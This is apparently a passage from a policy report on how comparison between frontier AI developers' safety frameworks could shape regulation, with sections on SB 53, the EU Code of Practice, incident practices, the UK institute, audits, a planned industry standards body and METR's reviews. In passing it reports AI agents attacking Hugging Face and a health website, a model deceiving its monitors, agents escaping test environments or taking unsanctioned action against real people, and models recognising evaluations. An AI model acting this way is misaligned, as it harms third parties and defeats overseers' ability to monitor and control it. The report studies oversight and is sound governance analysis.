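None of the promises covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. The first wouldn't apply because Anthropic would have no clear lead, and the second wouldn't apply if even one competitor were careless. This situation is quite likely because only a few months often separate the leading American companies, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so,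 but outsiders can't hold it to a pause it hasn't promised.

Anthropic says its previous policy applied regardless of whether other developers took the same measures. This slightly exaggerates the change, because in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found a clause about rivals in Anthropic's framework. The new policy made that exception the main rule for the most dangerous models.

### How three companies can lower the standard together

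Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, have a third competitor, Cedar. Each company receives 100 dangerous requests a month, all from different people. Alder's safeguards let 1 request through, Birch's 5 and Cedar's 10, so 16 people get dangerous help. Each company's framework allows it to match its least protected rival.

Strong filters are expensive and sometimes block innocent customers, so Alder and Birch relax theirs to Cedar's level, and 30 people now get help. Cedar then reads that testers got 20 out of 100 requests past Birch's filters. Cedar doesn't know that the testers used unusually difficult requests, so it relaxes its own safeguards to match. Cedar now actually lets 20 through, and Alder and Birch may follow. If they do, 60 people get help without any developer having broken a rule.

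| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | People who get help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| Alder and Birch match Cedar | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Cedar misjudges Birch, and the others follow | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| With a duty to publish reasons | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| With that duty and a fixed minimum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

If the companies had to publish their reasons before relaxing anything, Birch could point out Cedar's mistake in time to prevent the rise from 30 to 60. The rise from 16 to 30 might still happen, because Alder and Birch could accurately cite the 10 requests that Cedar lets through.

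A fixed minimum standard, such as letting through no more than 5 requests in 100 on an agreed test, would force Cedar to improve its safeguards or withdraw its model. Even if all three companies do only the minimum, 15 people get help, one fewer than at the start. But Alder has slipped from 1 to 5. The duty to publish reasons would also help here, because Alder would have to explain why it was weakening filters that already worked. If it keeps the filters to avoid explaining, the total falls to 11.

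OpenAI's clause is safer than the rule in this example because OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival it cites. If Alder had the same clause, it couldn't fall to Cedar's level. But it could go from 1 to 9 and still be more protective than Cedar, provided it judged that overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased.

### Does one company's restraint matter?

Anthropic defends its change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on the actions of every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

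A developer that shows restraint certainly gives something up. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a rival that doesn't monitor its models can use that computing power for something else. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (RBC-Ukraine) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds so that cautious companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage.

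Alder's filters matter a lot for anyone who uses the model they already have. Not all attackers compare companies, and Cedar's model may be less capable than Alder's. Anthropic's argument would be right about Alder if every attacker knew which company had the weakest filters. All 300 people would then take their requests to Cedar, and 30 would get help however good Alder's filters were.

The argument is weaker still for harm that a developer's own systems cause. Better containment at OpenAI could have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face, however careless other developers were. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, and if all of them accept it, each will wait for the others to be more cautious first.

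Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's theory of influence as a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance.

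If setting an example works as well as Amodei says, one company's restraint should count for more than Anthropic's policy implies. Both claims could be true if rivals copy only the practices that do little harm to their business. A competitor can publish a better risk report without losing many customers, but stopping training for three months is harder. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguard has the same limit, because it applies only when the cost is comparable or lower.

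Anthropic's recent behaviour has been more cautious than its three promises suggest. In November 2026 it postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei calls such steps voluntary and unilateral. They are good evidence that a developer can exercise some restraint in a close race, but because they are voluntary, Anthropic can also reverse them.

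### When comparison helps

Comparison tends to spread a better practice when outsiders can see it and a company loses little by adopting it. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's, are a promising recent example. Anthropic committed to admitting them in autumn 2026, and OpenAI soon began to do the same. The White House had called for similar steps by then, so imitation may not be the only reason. Low grades from outside raters may also spread better practices, though no developer has said that they do.

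A developer can use comparison to justify weakening its own rules if it may measure itself against its least careful rival and decide for itself what that rival's carelessness justifies. Publishing its reasons exposes bad excuses, but only a fixed minimum stops it from weakening its rules when the rival really is careless. OpenAI and Anthropic both now want industry-wide rules, but neither can impose a minimum on the other.

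## Has comparison changed what laws and official standards require?

A government could set the fixed minimum standard that OpenAI and Anthropic can't impose on each other. Comparison would help improve that standard if what reviewers learned about one developer reached the officials who write rules for all of them. By early December 2026 this seems to have happened once, and only in part, when California legally required developers to publish a safety framework, as the leading ones already did. Other laws and guidance include some of the mechanisms needed to do this again, but no official rule appears to have changed because someone compared two developers' safety arguments.

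### Tracing a change from one developer to the rules for all

In their pathogen trials, the invented developers Alder and Birch gave novices two hours and two weeks with the model, respectively. Suppose that Birch's novices began to succeed in the second week. The comparison changes the rules if four links hold:

1. Somebody compares the trials and finds that Alder's is too short to reveal the danger.
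2. They publish the finding or report it to an authority.
3. The authority writes a two-week trial into an official text.
4. Alder has to run the longer trial or explain why it needn't.

Each link must also cause the next. If the authority had already planned to demand longer trials, the comparison did not cause the change. Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because legislators and developers have borrowed from each other. For the last link, a duty to give reasons would be enough without a fine, provided that someone competent checks the reasons.

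### How publishing a framework became a duty

In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. SB 53 therefore requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

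This is close to one of Dorf and Sabel's rolling rules, in which the leading firms' practice becomes the standard for the rest. All four links are present, but the evidence for the first is weak. In their findings, the legislators mention hearings and the governor's report on frontier AI, but no particular comparison of developers. METR and SaferAI had both published comparisons by then, and these may have contributed, but the findings don't show whether they did.

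The practice was also already common and took fairly little effort. The law made other developers disclose as much, but it didn't require any developer to strengthen a safeguard.

### Best practice, once everybody agrees on it

Another clause in SB 53 could bring in later improvements. It requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but doesn't require the developer to adopt any of them. Alder could probably comply by writing that its staff read the Frontier Model Forum's reports and use whatever suits Alder's models.

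The word "consensus" may limit the clause further. SB 53 doesn't define it, but if Birch is the only developer that runs two-week trials, they can hardly be a consensus practice, and Alder needn't mention them. By the time a practice is a consensus, most developers have already adopted it without being legally required to. The clause therefore doesn't cover the case where comparison is most useful, when one firm does something better than the rest.

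OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In the introduction, it names an international standard for managing AI (ISO 42001), NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, then adds "industry best practices" without listing them there. This may well be all the law requires, but a reviewer couldn't tell from it which of Anthropic's or Google's practices OpenAI had considered and rejected.

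Developers face a stricter duty when they materially change their frameworks, and must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Over time, this should give outsiders dated justifications to compare. However, OpenAI's rival clause is in its Preparedness Framework, a separate document, so OpenAI might be able to relax a safeguard under that clause without having to publish a justification under California law.

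### What California may do with the filings

Developers have to tell the state more than they tell the public:

| What a large developer provides | Who can read it | What SB 53 requires the state to produce from it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework, and a transparency report with each new model | anyone | nothing |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, by default every three months | staff at the Office of Emergency Services with a specific need to know | nothing |
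| Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | the same office, which may pass them to lawmakers and other agencies | a yearly report to the legislature and governor, with anonymised and aggregated information |

The confidential summaries are the most promising material for comparing safety arguments. An official could read Alder's next to Birch's and notice that Birch's were far more careful. But SB 53 doesn't require the office to make that comparison or give it the power to make Alder do what Birch does. The office mostly deals with emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it may not employ anybody who could judge the difference.

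The yearly incident reports start in January 2027. Because there are only a handful of large developers, officials may have to remove a lot of detail to keep them anonymous, but a good report could still help. For example, if one developer took an hour to notice that a model was deceiving its monitors and another took a month, the office could publish both times without names, and every developer could ask how quickly its own monitoring would have caught the deception.

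How much the reports contain will also depend on the definition of an incident, which is narrow. Most of the categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably count only under that exception, if at all.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must also advise the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This advice can change which companies the law covers, but it isn't meant to address what those companies must do. For any requirement beyond publishing a framework, a finding from comparison could therefore lead to a change in the law only if legislators took it up on their own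 initiative.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, criticises the law for lacking "updateability". ARI wants a federal law that lets agencies start a formal process to set standards, draw on the best practices that emerge from companies' commitments, and hold companies to the result. This would connect comparison of companies' practices to legal requirements. But an agency with this power could also lock in a poor practice for years, which is the usual argument for rules that state only a goal. Starting from methods that some developer already uses reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

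ARI prefers New York's RAISE Act, which, as it stood in November 2025, required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A word like "reasonable" also makes comparison relevant, because a court would probably ask what other careful developers did in the same position. Alder's failure to follow a practice could then count against it, even if Birch was the only developer that followed it.

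### The EU's moving standard

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives other developers' practice more weight than SB 53 does. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods of assessing and reducing severe risks, so it can become stricter as the state of the art advances, without anybody rewriting it. The AI Office supervises these developers for the European Commission. If Birch published evidence that two-hour trials miss the danger, the Office could tell Alder that its short trial no longer met the Code. The third and fourth links would then happen together.

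Someone still has to decide whether the state of the art has moved. Alder could reply that one rival's experiment doesn't define it, or that long trials suit only models like Birch's. A peer reviewer would want to hear reasons like these, so the argument would be worth having.

The Code also lets developers do less testing when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. In principle, the earlier model could be a rival's, but the developer needs to know a good deal about that model's abilities, design and safeguards. Rivals seldom share this information, so in practice developers will nearly always use a model of their own. That may be for the best, because a developer that relied on a rival's careless assessment would inherit its mistakes and run fewer of the tests that might reveal them.

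Signatories send the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, mostly in confidence. OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework the public summary of the framework it maintains for the Code. Under the AI Act, the Office is expected to monitor how well signatories achieve the Code's objectives, and nothing obvious stops its staff from comparing two developers' reports. Confidentiality would keep them from giving Birch's report to Alder, but they could presumably ask Alder a question they thought of while reading it.

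There appears to be no public case of the Office making one developer change a method because another had a better one. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the Office gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026 and could settle such a matter by private letter. The EU has the means to turn comparisons between developers into requirements, but outsiders can't see whether the Office is using them.

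### The American incident practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents. NIST worked through its model-testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the document as the first government effort of its kind.

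The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls. They also recommend bringing in independent auditors and checking that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

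The document's definitions may help comparison more than its advice does. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and compromises the operator's rules or safeguards. Suppose agents at Alder and Birch both break out of a test environment. Alder's agent was following malicious instructions on a web page, while Birch's acted on its own. Only Birch has had a control incident, because the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. If both companies used this definition, a reader could compare their incident counts without working out what each had included.

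The definition is also much broader than California's, since it covers incidents in which nobody is hurt, and the agencies ask for reports of near misses too. But developers can choose whether to share this information with NIST and the National Security Agency, whereas California's narrower requirement is binding.

It is unclear whether any comparison of developers shaped the ten practices. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies drew on established cybersecurity guidance, the NIST centre's experience of testing models, and feedback from a task group in NIST's consortium. The task group works on monitoring and containing agents, so some of its members presumably knew what had gone wrong at their own companies. But feedback on a draft is not a comparison, and neither ExecutiveGov nor the National Law Review links any of the practices to a developer that had used it well or failed without it.

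The attack on Hugging Face can't be the whole explanation either. The White House had recommended work on AI incident response a year earlier, and NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, two months before the attack.

The practices are therefore an official text, but the first link is unproven and the fourth is missing. That could change in two ways. The agencies could compare the incidents that developers report and revise the practices accordingly. California could also make something like the practices binding, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal guidance in place of the state's own incident-reporting rules if the guidance is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the guidance would then break state law if it didn't comply with it. The October practices probably wouldn't qualify as written, because they let developers decide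 whether to share incidents with NIST.

OpenAI is writing its own framework for reporting serious cases of misaligned behaviour. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the company hopes the framework will inform federal rules. A good company scheme could save federal agencies a lot of work. But if they adopted OpenAI's scheme without looking at how Anthropic or Google reports incidents, the rules would have changed through lobbying, and nobody would know whether they reflected the best available practice.

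### The UK institute's plan

Four days before the American practices appeared, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a broader plan. The plan followed the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems. The institute thinks AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially since dangers now appear while a model is still in development. It wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't trying to mandate anything.

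Few organisations are better placed than the AI Security Institute to supply the first link. It has tested models from several developers, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. A team that had attacked both Alder's and Birch's monitors would know which had missed more attacks, and could often explain why. It could then recommend the better design without naming the developer.

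The plan is much vaguer about the third link, where best practice only *could* inform a standard, and it deliberately omits the fourth. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. That is a good reason for it not to issue orders, but it also raises the worry that the institute will recommend what most developers already accept, because it needs to keep its access to the ones that object.

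Recommendations can still gain legal force elsewhere. If the institute's work led to an international standard, large developers would have to describe in their Californian frameworks how they approach it. The same applies to the guidance for testers that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners in other countries completed in July. California would require only a description, but an EU official could use the standard as evidence of the state of the art.

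### Australia proposes a duty to keep up

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate protections for frontier AI. On the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

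- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

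The last duty is the most relevant to comparison. If an independent evaluator found that Birch's trial catches a danger that Alder's misses, the regulator could update the standard, and Alder would have to respond. The duty's effect depends largely on whether "respond" means comply with the new standard or only consider it. The announcement did not include a draft bill, a start date or a test for which companies the law would cover.

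The government also expects the institute to provide oversight as global standards evolve, which suggests that Australia may adopt standards written elsewhere. That would be sensible for a country without a large frontier developer, but it would leave others to compare developers.

The government hasn't settled how far it may use a company's own disclosures against the company. A parliamentary committee recommended wider "limited use protections", which would restrict how information that a company volunteers about an unauthorised activity can be used in enforcement. The announcement doesn't mention them, though the government has accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar. Such protections would probably make reports of near misses franker, for the same reason that the nuclear operators keep their reviews private, but if they were too generous, a company could escape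 a penalty by confessing first.

Piper Alderman finds that each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in the committee's 12 October letter to the prime minister. A tracing test needs this kind of record. The record leads back to the committee's advice and, at least in part, to an incident, but it doesn't show that anyone had compared developers. The committee's full report, which was due by 30 November, may show what evidence the committee relied on.

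### Would audits create comparable records?

In 2026 California's legislature passed two bills about the people who check AI developers. According to Lehane, SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet rules on independence, transparency and accountability. Both were on their way to the governor when OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September. OpenAI has also supported Illinois's SB 315 and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill.

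An auditor who examined both Alder and Birch would see things that outside raters can't, but rules about who may audit don't determine what the auditor asks. If one auditor confirms that Alder followed its framework and another confirms the same about Birch, their reports don't show whose trial was better. The chemical industry's certifiers also checked procedures, with no visible effect on pollution or accidents.

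To create comparable records, a law in California, Illinois or elsewhere would have to give auditors some common questions, require them to record their methods and reasons, and have them send the results to one authority that reads them all. Without that last step, a confidentiality agreement could stop an auditor who noticed a difference between developers from reporting it.

Lehane hopes that states will converge on common safeguards and that Congress will then write them into federal law, which he calls "reverse federalism". Common audit rules would make records easier to compare. However, legislators who copy one another's statutes are comparing laws, not developers, and they may settle on whatever the companies already accept. OpenAI says it would rather have Congress require independent assessments, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive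 information. That would probably be better for comparison than a different scheme in each state, because a single authority could hold the records.

### Where each route breaks

| Instrument | Comparison input | Revision mechanism | Binding force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | leading developers' published frameworks, then "industry-consensus" practices | the legislature can amend it, with yearly official advice on three definitions | fines of up to $1 million per violation | loop completed once, for publishing frameworks; otherwise breaks at adoption |
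| EU Code of Practice | "state of the art" methods, and confidential reports from several developers | the AI Office's view of the state of the art, or a revised Code | voluntary to sign, with AI Act duties behind it | machinery for all four links, but no public case |
| US incident practices | consortium feedback, and incidents that developers choose to share | the agencies can revise them | none | official text exists; first link unproven, fourth missing |
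| UK best-practice plan | the institute's tests of several developers' models and monitors | best practice may inform formal standards | none | machinery for the first two links only |
| Australia's proposal | independent evaluations and incident reports | updated standards to which companies must respond | none until Parliament passes a law | a design, without a draft bill |
| California's audit bills | audits of several developers | none that would turn findings into new safety rules | would bind auditors more than developers | would break at reporting unless findings reach a common authority |

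### What evidence would show that a loop had closed?

The most convincing evidence would be a standard requiring a practice that was rare when officials adopted it. Suppose a new standard required two-week trials, only Birch had run them before, and the drafting record cited a comparison showing what shorter trials had missed. It would be hard to credit anything except the comparison. A standard that requires what most developers already do is weaker evidence because the drafters could have found the idea elsewhere. California's one success is hard to interpret for the same reason.

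The developer's reply would also leave evidence. If Alder lengthened its trials after the standard changed, California law would probably require it to publish a justification within 30 days, and the justification would almost certainly have to mention the standard. A published reason for keeping the short trial would also count, if someone had the authority to reject it.

California's first reports should arrive early in 2027. It would be a good sign if the incident report described differences in how quickly developers detected or contained an incident, and a much better one if legislators or a developer then acted on the report. For the federal practices, a good sign would be a second edition that identifies which kinds of near miss led to which changes. The AI Office could publish anonymised examples of methods it no longer accepts as state of the art, which would show outsiders that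 comparison had changed its requirements without disclosing any developer's file.

The UK institute has already kept this kind of record about one of its own failures. During a cyber test, its agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report, then an account of security changes to its tests, and later an investigation of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, behaved this way. If officials documented comparisons between developers in the same way, outsiders wouldn't have to guess from the dates whether a comparison had caused a new rule.

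## Who could run a binding peer review?

A binding peer review would need both a comparison of developers' safety arguments and the power to make developers change. The people who now make such comparisons mostly lack that power, and the officials who have it seldom compare the arguments. Each developer would have to file a safety case, answer the reviewers' questions, and then either meet the revised standard or face a consequence for refusing. The developers could run the review themselves or leave it to an industry standards body, independent reviewers who see several companies' files, or a regulator.

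### Five developers, twenty reviews

Developers employ many of the people best able to spot a weak argument about a frontier model, so the obvious plan is for them to review one another. Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar, the invented developers, have two more competitors, Dogwood and Elm. Each of the five reviews the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 reviews:

| Reviewer | Alder's case | Birch's case | Cedar's case | Dogwood's case | Elm's case |
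|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Birch | 5 | – | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Cedar | 9 | 10 | – | 11 | 12 |
| Dogwood | 13 | 14 | 15 | – | 16 |
| Elm | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | – |

Every row and every column contains four reviews, so each company is reviewed by the same companies it reviews. In review 1, Alder might find that Birch's filters fail. A harsh report could delay Birch's launch by a month and win Alder some customers. But Birch writes review 5, and if it retaliates with a harsh report, Alder loses a month too. So Alder's reviewers may decide that the fault is minor. The two companies never have to discuss this, and outsiders would see only two favourable reviews.

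Nobody seems to have measured this kind of reciprocal leniency among AI developers. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each explained how its own tests had made the other's models look worse than they were. These explanations were probably honest, and neither company lost anything by giving them. If a bad result could have stopped a launch, outsiders would have had more trouble telling a fair correction from a favour. Rivals could also be too harsh, especially if their own models weren't due for review for another year.

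A rota could cut the number of reviews from twenty to ten and prevent any two companies from judging each other in the same round. For example, Alder could review Birch and Cedar, while Dogwood and Elm reviewed Alder, with the other companies following the same pattern. However, all five would still benefit from an easy standard. Nuclear operators also lend inspectors to examine one another's plants, but the permanent staff of their institute run the reviews and a federal agency licenses the plants. AI developers would be more useful for supplying specialists and asking awkward questions than for acting as judges.

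### A standards authority without a supervisor

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that he expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, frontier models would have to pass the body's assessment. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

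Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that they had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order lacked enough support inside the administration.

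The authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. FINRA's decisions therefore bind even unwilling firms, though a firm that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal to the Commission. The companies' plan includes a similar private body but no government agency to supervise it. Stan adds that the authority's enforcement powers remained unspecified.

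The fullest account of the plan is a Chinese article, 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on The Information's story. The authority would support outside testing before release, set incident-reporting rules, certify auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. This last task is close to peer review, because two companies that had both promised "adequate safeguards" would each have to find out what the other meant.

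It is less clear who would take part. 李 reports that the companies didn't expect to include Meta, or many developers of open models, in the first round of assessments, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. But a review that leaves out some competitors gives participants a reason to cite what those competitors do, and OpenAI and Anthropic already have clauses that let them respond to a rival's weaker safeguards.

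The choice of leaders could also create conflicts of interest. The working group had discussed Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as possible science advisers. Both know the subject extremely well. But if they helped write the standard, METR would be less independent when it reviewed a developer against it, and Christiano would be helping to set rules for a company whose foundation he helps govern. The group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list, so these conflicts might never arise.

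The Standards Authority doesn't appear to have launched as of early December 2026. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had, but better-sourced reports said only that the companies hoped it would launch by the end of the year or in early 2027, and no reliable report of a launch has followed.

If the authority launches, it could help considerably with two of the five conditions, a common goal and comparable accounts. It would be weak on the duty to answer. The chemical industry's programme had a common code but went a long time without expelling a member. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. This gives them a reason to write standards, but the government didn't name a rule that would be worse for them if they failed.

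### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which commentators discussed in October, is the same document. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* explains that Trump posted the text under the first name and that the second is its title. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

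Each company agreed to four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that faults get fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company deals with any problems

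On 3 December, administration officials met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They aim for the board committee to meet by the end of January 2027, when their minimum standards for internal controls are also due.

Hiring an external auditor would be progress for a company that doesn't have one. But under the accord, auditors check only whether a company's controls operate "as intended". If Alder intended its filters to catch 90% of dangerous requests and they do, Alder passes, even if Birch has shown that filters can catch 99%.

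Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Six auditors could therefore write reports that nobody reads together. The best opportunity for comparison is the regular meetings the companies have promised to hold to set standards and best practices. They could compare their auditors' findings there, but the published terms don't require them to.

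The accord does include a duty to answer, because each board committee has to see that problems get fixed. But the company owes this duty to its own directors, who may know little about pathogen tests and have a financial interest in the launch. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

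*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function (2025)* suggests that the companies also have to decide what the accord team should examine. An internal audit can cover individual models, the systems built around them, or the company's decision-making, and testing the models gives the most direct view of dangerous capabilities. An accord team that checks only procedures could miss those capabilities even if it followed its instructions perfectly.

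### Reviewers who read the whole file

METR has come closest to reviewing a developer's safety argument as a peer reviewer would. Its first such review (METR, 2025) covered a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and a critical draft review by one of Anthropic's teams. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

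METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). In May it reviewed the part of a later risk report about the danger that models might automate AI research (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and its earlier reviews record that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for each review. This is much more access than outside raters get.

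METR broadly agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was low. According to a machine-written summary on the aggregator PulseAugur, its main disagreements were about the quality of the reasoning. Claude might have recognised some of the tests, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model was well aligned, and Anthropic might have missed some bad behaviour. Both objections are defeaters, and they would apply equally to OpenAI's models.

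Anthropic changed its documents. It gave METR a version of the Opus 4.6 report dated 11 February, then another on 3 March. METR reviewed both and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second. The same thing happened with the May review. The sequence suggests that METR's questions prompted some of the revisions. A better-argued report is useful, but these revisions don't show that Anthropic strengthened a safeguard or delayed a release.

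The reviews also happen only if someone decides to have them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but hadn't. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews, published in October and November, of two sections of that report. If a review is binding, the developer can't choose which sections to submit.

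All these reviews concern a single developer, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which considers whether AI agents inside these companies could deliberately cause harm. METR tested the companies' internal models, with access to the reasoning the models write before answering, and read non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. It also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they use AI at work.

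According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's own summary, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but it couldn't edit METR's conclusions. This arrangement suits peer review because one team sees all the companies' evidence and no company has to show its files to a rival. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

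It isn't publicly known what the four companies did with their private reports. None of them had to publish a reply, and outsiders can't tell whether one company adopted a control because METR had seen it work at another. METR has had other chances to make such comparisons. Its *Featured Research* page lists a March 2026 test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In October METR published a similar test of OpenAI's systems, in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. Testers who know both companies' systems could ask either company why its monitor misses something the other's catches.

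METR isn't completely independent of the companies it reviews. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR would have little to publish without this access, and each company can withdraw it. A law that guaranteed access would solve much of this problem. So would a common fund, if developers had to pay into it and couldn't choose who reviewed them.

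### Evaluators who stay, and auditors with levels

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to admit, would see more than a reviewer who reads a finished report. Amodei's September essay proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to check safety measures, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Suppose Alder ran a two-hour trial and a two-week trial, disliked the longer one's results, and put only the shorter one in its safety case. A visiting reviewer might never learn about the longer trial, but an embedded evaluator probably would.

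The pledges help less with comparing developers. An evaluator at Alder and another at Birch would each know only one company well, and their contracts could forbid them to talk to each other. People who spend years inside a company may also come to share its assumptions. Moving evaluators between developers every year or so would help with both problems, though each developer would worry about what a new evaluator remembered from the previous developer.

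*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more formal system in which auditors assess a whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions. It defines a series of AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much a reader can conclude from a particular audit. It recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

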